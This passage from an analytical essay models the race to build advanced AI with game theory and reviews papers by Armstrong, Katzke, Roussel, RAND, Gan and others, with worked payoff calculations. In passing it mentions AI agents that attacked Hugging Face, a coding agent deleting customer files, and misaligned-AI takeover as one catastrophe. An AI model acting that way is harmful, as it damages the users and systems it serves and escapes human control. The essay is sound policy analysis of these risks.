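| Restraint is dominant | 60 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 70 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

### What each game implies

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a country that races gets 90 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 48 instead of 18 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 48 each, though both would prefer the 60 they would get if both held back. Defenders of speed usually have this game in mind, and they are right that in it a country that stops alone makes itself worse off. As in the first bakery game, only a change in the payoffs would help. Racing would no longer be the best reply if someone could impose a penalty of more than 30 for it.

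Greater danger turns the game into a *stag hunt*, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to run after a passing hare. If the rival holds back, we now get 60 by doing the same and only 50 by racing. If the rival races, we still do better by racing, with 24 against 10. As in the second bakery game, there are two Nash equilibria and our choice depends on trust. If *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 60*t* + 10(1 − *t*) to us and racing is worth 50*t* + 24(1 − *t*). Holding back is better when *t* is above 14/24, or about 58 percent. Inspections, and anything else that makes a rival's restraint visible, can therefore end the race without a penalty by raising our estimate of *t*, and speeches about winning at any cost can restart it by lowering that estimate.

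*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, coming second is tolerable but a race between two is very dangerous. If the rival holds back, we get 80 by racing and 70 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 24 by racing and 48 by holding back, so we should hold back. This reverses the usual force of premise 5, because being sure that the rival will race anyway becomes a reason not to. But each side can gain by committing itself first, for example by spending so much that it can't turn back, and if both do so, they get 24 each. A sensible policy in chicken is to keep a way of stopping, and to bargain over who builds what and who shares in the benefits.

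When the risk from a lone racer is 40 percent instead of 20, restraint is the dominant strategy. Against a cautious rival, holding back yields 70 and racing yields 60. Against a racing rival, the payoffs are 36 and 24. Neither side needs a treaty to hold back if both judge the danger accurately. A player that races in this case has misjudged the risk or has different payoffs from the public's. Grace observes that most of us may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot.

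### When "no choice" follows

Against a rival that holds back, racing is the best reply only if (1 − *q*)*W* is more than *C*, which means that *q* must be below 1 − *C*/*W*. With *C* at 60, that limit is 40 percent. The formula doesn't include *L*, the value of the rival's win, so even a strong fear of a Chinese victory gives us no reason to race while China holds back.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point in reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." But dread of losing does make restraint more fragile. If *L* in the stag hunt falls from 20 to −50, we need to be 78 percent sure that the rival will hold back, rather than 58 percent.

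A negative *L* means that the rival's safe victory would be worse than a catastrophe. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expressed that view. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

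Against a rival that races, *L* matters much more. We should race only if (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 exceeds (1 − *q*)*L*. The table shows how dangerous a race between two must be before we do better by staying out, if the rival racing alone creates a 20 percent risk.

| Value to us of the rival's win (our own is worth 100) | Stay out if two racers would raise the risk above |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
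| 20 | 73% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 90 | 24% |

Someone who values the rival's win at 90 should stay out even if joining would add only five percentage points of risk. That value seems too generous to an authoritarian rival, but 0 may be too low. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. If a rival's lead would leave us with much of our independence, *L* is well above 0.

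The claim that an arms race leaves no choice holds without further assumptions only in the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it also requires that we distrust the rival. In chicken, racing makes sense only if we expect the rival to hold back.

Some people see no dilemma. If *C* in the prisoner's dilemma were 40 instead of 60, both sides would prefer a race, worth 48, to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. Andreessen's view fits this game. He sees great benefits and no danger, so he has no reason to want a treaty, even one that China would keep.

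### When the two sides see different risks

So far both players have agreed about the danger. Suppose instead that one government believes the low risks from the prisoner's dilemma and the other believes the high ones from the stag hunt. The unworried government races whatever happens. The worried one would rather that both held back, but it can see that its rival will race. It then races too, despite believing that the race has a 60 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, because it estimates its payoff at 24 if it races and 10 if it holds back alone.

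The outcome is different with the values from chicken. Suppose the unworried side puts the risk at 10 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, while the worried side puts it at 40 and 70 percent. The unworried side always races and the worried side always holds back, so the system is built by the people who worried least about it. *Triple Risk* calls this danger the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Defenders of speed are right that a careful country's restraint can have this result. But if the careful country's estimates are correct, it would still make things worse by joining the race.

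Two worried governments can also race by mistake. Suppose both believe the risks are as high as in the stag hunt, but each thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the other believes this too. Each is then at most 50 percent confident that the other will hold back. Each needs 58 percent confidence to hold back itself, so both race. Either would have held back if it had known what the other believed.

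This makes public statements important. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Xi Jinping mentioned in a recent speech the risk of losing control of AI. But a Chinese official who believes Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment should conclude that Washington will race no matter what China does.

### The argument that the race is a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

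They warn that a rival that fears defeat may start a war, and that AI may improve too fast to control. They also point to a dilemma over spying. The leader gains little by racing if spies can steal its work, but the rival has more reason to attack if they can't. Even if the leader keeps control of the AI, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over the rival, which makes a coup far more likely.

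Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint dominant.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will too, so imperfect inspections would be enough. The threshold in the stag hunt above was 58 percent. The thresholds differ only because the payoffs do, and Katzke and Futerman chose theirs without deriving them from the dangers they describe.

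They also claim that any "non-negligible" chance of these disasters would make both states prefer restraint, which is too strong. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe isn't negligible, yet a state that races alone still gains. In a similar example of their own, America thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, but that if it abstains there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which America considers just as bad. A government concerned only with survival will build unless an agreement could bring that 20 percent below 10.

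*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes one payoff at a time. The numbers represent only the order of preference.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than they admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
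| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The case for greater danger is the strongest part of the paper. It lists five kinds of catastrophe, among them preventive war, deliberate misuse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines, and notes that solving alignment directly removes only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

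But these arguments don't turn the game into a stag hunt. After the third step, racing is as good as holding back against a cautious rival and better against a racing one. The paper says racing is then no longer dominant, but a player still never does worse by racing than by holding back. The game becomes a stag hunt only at the fourth step, when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. Part of that increase comes from deterrence, meaning threats to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects, and the paper leaves open whether deterrence would do more good than harm. Most of the rest depends on cooperation working, and the paper also leaves open how likely governments are to achieve it. It takes no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race whatever we do, on the grounds that such certainty is unrealistic. That is reasonable, but it leaves the strictest form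 of premise 5 unanswered.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A more useful question than what the game is called is how much danger it takes to change it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple formula. Take mutual restraint as the starting point, and compare what a side would gain from winning with what it would lose in a catastrophe. Racing against a cautious rival stops paying when the risk exceeds

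gain ÷ (gain + loss).

In the first two games above, winning is 40 better than mutual restraint and a catastrophe is 60 worse, so the limit is 40 ÷ 100, or 40 percent. The limit falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. At a risk of 5 percent, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers, a catastrophe has to be more than 19 times as bad for racing to stop being the best reply. Someone who thinks of extinction as the loss of everything could easily consider it that bad. But a reader of the post replied that a leader may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, and so put a very high value on winning.

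Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, apply a more detailed version of this idea to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each decide once whether to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. *D* is the harm from a catastrophe, measured on the same scale. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds.

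| Assumptions | Both pausing is stable if *D* is above | A state should pause even if its rival races if *D* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, and a lone racer wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize, and a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |

On the assumptions in the first row, the states are bound to race if *D* is below 1.6 and bound to pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each state does best to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. So even in a winner-takes-all contest, a state that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good (*D* = 2) should keep to a pause as long as its rival does.

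Unequal states behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides raced. If *D* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause but the laggard should race, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this *subversion*. This is their model's best support for American fears about China, because a trailing country may have to fear catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will stop. Even so, the leader in this example does better by pausing.

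The paper's main weakness is its definition of a pause. When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and apparently no loss from the delay. This is an agreement to build carefully, not a moratorium, under which nobody builds. For equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, this careful race is worth 0.5 to each. If a real moratorium were worth only 0.25, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. A moratorium could still serve both states' interests, but they would have to fear a catastrophe more than the paper suggests.

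Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Much of their evidence on governments dates from 2023 and 2024, when countries signed declarations and founded safety institutes. By September 2026, Trump and Johnson were rejecting even a slowdown. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for the ban. That is a reason to treat the paper's account of the political trend with some caution, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

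### A prisoner's dilemma from RAND

Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In 2025, RAND published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon). Despite the title, the paper's model produces a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions.

Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Let *x* be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first against one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

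(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If it is smaller than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10, but mutual caution is stable if *c* is 20. Abraham and colleagues infer that cooperation becomes possible once both governments recognise that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and each can verify what the other is doing.

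Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it would require, among other things, that the slower country be more likely to finish first. But this result depends on their assumption that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, joining a rival that has already accelerated adds no danger, so it is always the best reply. If the cost is instead 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, then in the same example a country gets 60 if both stay at the baseline and 66 if it accelerates alone. If its rival accelerates, it gets 34 by staying at the baseline and only 30 by accelerating too. The game is then chicken, because each country does better by accelerating only if its rival stays at the baseline. Abraham and colleagues mention a cost that rises when the second country accelerates as a possible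 extension, and Grace had already listed it among the things that could change the game.

Their model also assumes that exactly one country will build AGI even if both are cautious, which leaves out the possibility that nobody builds it. It gives both governments the same view of the danger, so it can't represent a race in which only one is worried. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) analyzes several versions of the race and likewise finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

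These games are simpler than the real choice. Real rivals meet repeatedly and can respond to what the other has done. They can also choose something between racing at full speed and holding back. For example, a company can give up a little safety testing to release a model a few weeks sooner.

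## Models in which rivals give up safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled teams that can give up safety for speed, and much later work starts from their model. The danger of a race results from how much safety each team chooses to give up, whereas in the games above it was built into the payoffs.

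### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely is the winner's own *s*, whatever precautions the losers took. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe for everyone.

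A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a catastrophe, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's success.

Dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 5, a team that skips precautions can rarely catch a highly capable one. If µ is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on who takes fewer precautions, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

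### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it if the leader's safety level is *s*. Or it can overtake. To make up the gap it has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and since that is then its chance of success, overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ. The trailing team is indifferent when

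*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ ÷ *e*.

This is the paper's result, with safety capped at 1. The trailing team would overtake a leader that took more care than this, and a leader that took less would add danger without gaining anything.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6. The trailing team then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which is worth no more. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the trailing team would have got 0.4 by letting the leader win and nearly 0.5 by overtaking.

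In this example, the leader always wins, but the second-place team determines how dangerous the winning AI is. That gives some support to people who want America far ahead of China, because a long lead leaves room for caution. But the lead has to come from capability, because a leader that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

### Enmity, numbers and knowledge

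Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. For *n* teams, the equilibrium safety levels are as follows, again with a cap of 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ *en* |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | Δ ÷ *e* for the winner |

The formula in the first row comes from comparing the expected gain and loss from a very small cut in safety. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins. This happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ ÷ *en*.

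The overall risk of catastrophe is the average risk across all the capabilities the rivals might randomly be assigned. The table applies the paper's formulas to six cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
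| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity never makes things worse, but adding teams usually does, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. With two teams the average gap is a third of µ, and with five the average gap between the best two is a sixth of µ. The last two rows, where teams know only their own capability, are an exception. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and if capability counts for a lot, the best of five teams is rarely weak.

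The paper's oddest result is that more information tends to raise the risk. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average from taking risks, while a leader that sees a rival just behind has to cut corners on safety. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous outcome requires all of them to be weak, but when they also know each other's, it only requires the top two to be close. Both situations become rarer as µ grows, but having only weak teams becomes rare much faster. With low enmity and a small µ, the order reverses and teams that know only their own capability face the higher risk, as the fourth row shows.

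This is compatible with the stag hunt, where inspections could end a race by showing whether the rival was holding back. The information here is about how capable the rival is. A government could want to know whether its rival is holding back and still be safer not knowing how capable it is. In practice it is hard to learn one without the other, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

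The result also depends on the team with the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the two-team model, using a number called *decisiveness* to set how much a lead in score improves a team's chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.3 wins 86 percent of the time when decisiveness is 6, but only 57 percent when it is 1. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 formula. In the paper's main illustration, letting rivals know each other's capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, sharing the information is safer, because a team with a narrow lead no longer gains much by cutting corners.

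They interpret the missile scare of the late 1950s as a race that open information would have calmed. They see Sputnik as the opposite case, in which a public launch showed two close rivals how close they were and started a race. Published tests have also made the gap between American and Chinese AI models fairly public. Whether that helps depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured.

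### Safer technology and cheaper computing

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when teams trade safety for speed, research that makes the technology safer can backfire through *risk compensation*, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each point, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

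In one example in their preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and vary the chance that deploying the most powerful version ends in disaster. Below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state holds off. Above 20 percent, the leader holds off too, and if the trailing state catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. If research then cuts the danger of the powerful version from 21 percent to 16 percent, the chance that the whole race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent, given the draft's other figures.

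Further safety improvements do lower the risk once both states are deploying the powerful version anyway. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when rivals are still holding back out of fear. Companies that already release their best models as soon as they can are not holding back much, so the risk of backfiring is a weak argument against safety research today.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that a lopsided race can be more dangerous than a close one. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard may gamble on an unsafe deployment because it expects to lose otherwise. The danger falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a long lead makes the leader more careful.

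Governments can also change the price of computing power, for instance with taxes or subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that when competitors are alike, more expensive computing promotes safety only if extra computing raises performance faster than it raises safety. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can reduce the risk to any level, however low, but choosing the recipient is difficult. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often makes everyone less safe. A government trying to back the most careful AI company would therefore need to know that the difference was large, and every company has a reason to exaggerate how much more careful it is than its rivals.

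### Many companies and one prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When an industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, reaching AGI changes from an expected gain for them to an expected loss, but they still race.

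A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. This explains how executives can sincerely warn of disaster while building the technology they warn about. It also means that their willingness to invest billions doesn't prove they think the gamble is a good one.

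Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on AGI's danger changes at the critical number of companies. With few companies, more computing power can make AGI safer because some of it goes into safety. In that case, a cap on computing power would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore favour combining policies, such as having fewer companies and giving them more room to work safely. The leading companies would benefit from that advice, so competition officials would have reason to examine it closely.

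In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to separate the wish to win from the other causes of speed in AI development. The model has three laboratories, which each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It covers a *takeoff period*, from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

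| Case | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all three, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The tiny shares in the middle rows still produce progress because computing power doubles every six months in the model. The common rule maximises the laboratories' combined expected profit, so owners who cared only about money would choose to take almost four times as long if they could bind one another to it.

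Gan breaks down the pressure to race by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. He measures cumulative danger on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.0025, which compensates only for getting the profits later. A racing laboratory requires about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 again compensates for later profits, 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 comes from the wish to beat the others to the prize.

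That last figure comes from Gan's assumptions rather than from measurement. He assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing on capability and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two causes can't explain. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The split also depends on the order of the steps. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the laboratories already count all the danger they cause closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

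Below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, makes the laboratories spend half their computing on capability. The medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers are lower, at 5 and 10 percent, although they don't refer to a full-speed takeoff. The gap between racing and a common rule remains in every case Gan reports, but the share he assigns to commercial rivalry is much less certain.

In the main version of Gan's model, adding laboratories speeds up the race. Two laboratories would use 11 percent of their computing for capability, while four would use 95 percent, and the risk would rise from 53 to 81 percent. Publishing every discovery immediately would have the opposite effect, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals who could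 read what they publish.

He applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies agreed to safety audits but to no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. If audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5 percent to 25, the laboratories would take still more computing away from customers and put 75 percent into capability. The risk would fall substantially, from 75 percent to 54, but the accord doesn't require laboratories to raise their safety share. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

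### How people play the race

All these models assume that players calculate their moves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and always earned more that round. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

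Unsafe play carried a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows what the rules imply on average for players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
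|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum is 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. The other two rows are stag hunts. When the maximum is 60 percent, Safe is better for a player who is at least 68 percent sure that the rival will also choose it. When the maximum is 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough.

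Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Players in a group added later, at 10 percent, did choose Unsafe more often. A separate test of each player's taste for gambling didn't predict their choices.

The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds of playing Unsafe rose by a factor of about 2.4. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated, but it is consistent with earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments. It suggests that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, and that safe behaviour might too.

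The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind played Unsafe more often only after a round in which both players had been Safe, and that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to do so again. The experiment also left out the central feature of the 2013 model, because playing Unsafe endangered only the player who did it, not the rival or the public. Han's research received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing, though the paper reports plainly that its main predictions failed.

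In August 2026 a group that included both researchers gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compares the first five rounds from 60 records of play for each model with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models.

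OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but players with similar averages can play differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into eleven common patterns, people's games appeared in every pattern, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. People reacted mostly to the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano reacted more to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models reacted more to the level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was more reckless when it was behind. When told that it was a risk-taking executive, it was instead more reckless in the lead.

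A model can also play without keeping track of what is happening in the game. In a separate check, a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. That model is far behind the frontier, so the failure may not carry over to stronger ones. The differences between the other seven models are reason enough not to use a language model in place of human rivals in a simulated race, because the choice of model could determine the result.

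### One winner, one trade-off and no regulator

In the 2013 model, one team wins and only its safety matters. But real companies run powerful systems at the same time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to belong to the winner of a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues change the model so that the loser's safety matters too. Each side then takes less care, because its precautions slow only itself, while it gets only part of the safety benefit. If both sides' safety counts equally, enmity is 1, and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, then safety halves. With µ at 1, the risk rises from 50 percent to 75 percent.

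*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds prize sharing to the 2013 model, which makes the race safer. In the two-team example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, suppose the winner has promised a quarter of the prize to the loser. The trailing team would now lose its share if the leader's AI failed, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.45 without being overtaken. This works only if the winner would still keep its promise once it had the world's most powerful AI.

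The models also tend to assume a fixed tradeoff between safety and speed. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety takes away one unit of speed, and Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium likewise assumes that precautions reduce capability. Some safety work doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, since a coding agent that deletes its customer's files is hard to sell. But months of testing against a rare catastrophe win few customers, so the assumption looks about right for that kind of work. The tradeoff can also change over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research advances at its own steady rate, so it can catch up when a company slows down.

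The 2013 model includes neither the public nor a regulator, so a reckless team can be punished only by a rival winning. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes the kind of race later used in the experiment, in which unsafe teams move faster and avoid the cost of precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version in which an unsafe team may be found out and lose its earnings for the round. With the experiment's payoffs, a team facing a safe rival earns 2.4 a round if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. Leaving the final prize aside, the unsafe team therefore earns less on average once the chance of being found out exceeds 58 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government can make private companies more careful by entering the race with a cautious public project.

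A legal minimum has an even larger effect in the two-team example, again with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1. If a regulator requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.5, the trailing team can no longer undercut the leader by dropping its safety to nearly zero. The leader can then raise its own safety to 0.8, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 70 percent to 20 percent.

At an enmity of 1, if the rule binds only the leader, the trailing team drops its safety to just under 0.2, wins, and causes a catastrophe 80 percent of the time, so the race argument is correct in this case. At an enmity of 0.5, the same rule does no harm, because the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.6 without it.

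## Models of races over time

If the race is over once a team wins, a team that won by dropping its precautions faces no retaliation from its rivals. Rivals who will compete again have to consider how the other side will respond. This can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if they detect cheating in time.

### Holding back as long as the other does

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two countries choose every year whether to race or hold back. Each year, a country gets 90 if it races while the other holds back, 60 if both hold back and 48 if both race. Both follow a rule called a *grim trigger*, under which each holds back until the other races, and then races for ever.

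Let δ be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is lower if the country is impatient, or if the contest might be over by next year. Cheating gains 30 this year (90 instead of 60) and loses 12 in every later year (48 instead of 60). Those later losses are worth 12δ ÷ (1 − δ) today, so restraint holds if

δ ≥ (90 − 60) ÷ (90 − 48) ≈ 0.71.

Racing every year is still an equilibrium too, so repetition makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

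Punishing for ever is also risky, since a single false alarm would end restraint permanently. A milder rule can work. At a weight of 0.9, a cheater punished with four years of racing before restraint resumes loses about 37, more than the 30 it gained. Three years would be just too short, because the cheater would lose only about 29.

If cheating goes unnoticed and the cheater collects 90 a year for *k* years before its rival responds, restraint holds only if δ^*k* is at least 0.71. When δ is 0.9, restraint can survive three years of unnoticed cheating (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) but not four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The delay it can survive shrinks quickly as δ falls.

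| Weight on next year | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.6 years |
| 0.9 | 3.2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months |

The last row is most relevant to people who expect AI to improve itself soon. If the race could easily end within a year or two, next year should get a low weight, so restraint depends on catching a cheater within months.

### If cheating wins for good

All of this assumes that the cheater can still lose something after cheating. If one year of secret racing wins permanently, the cheater gets 90 every year, and restraint is not worthwhile however much the cheater values the future.

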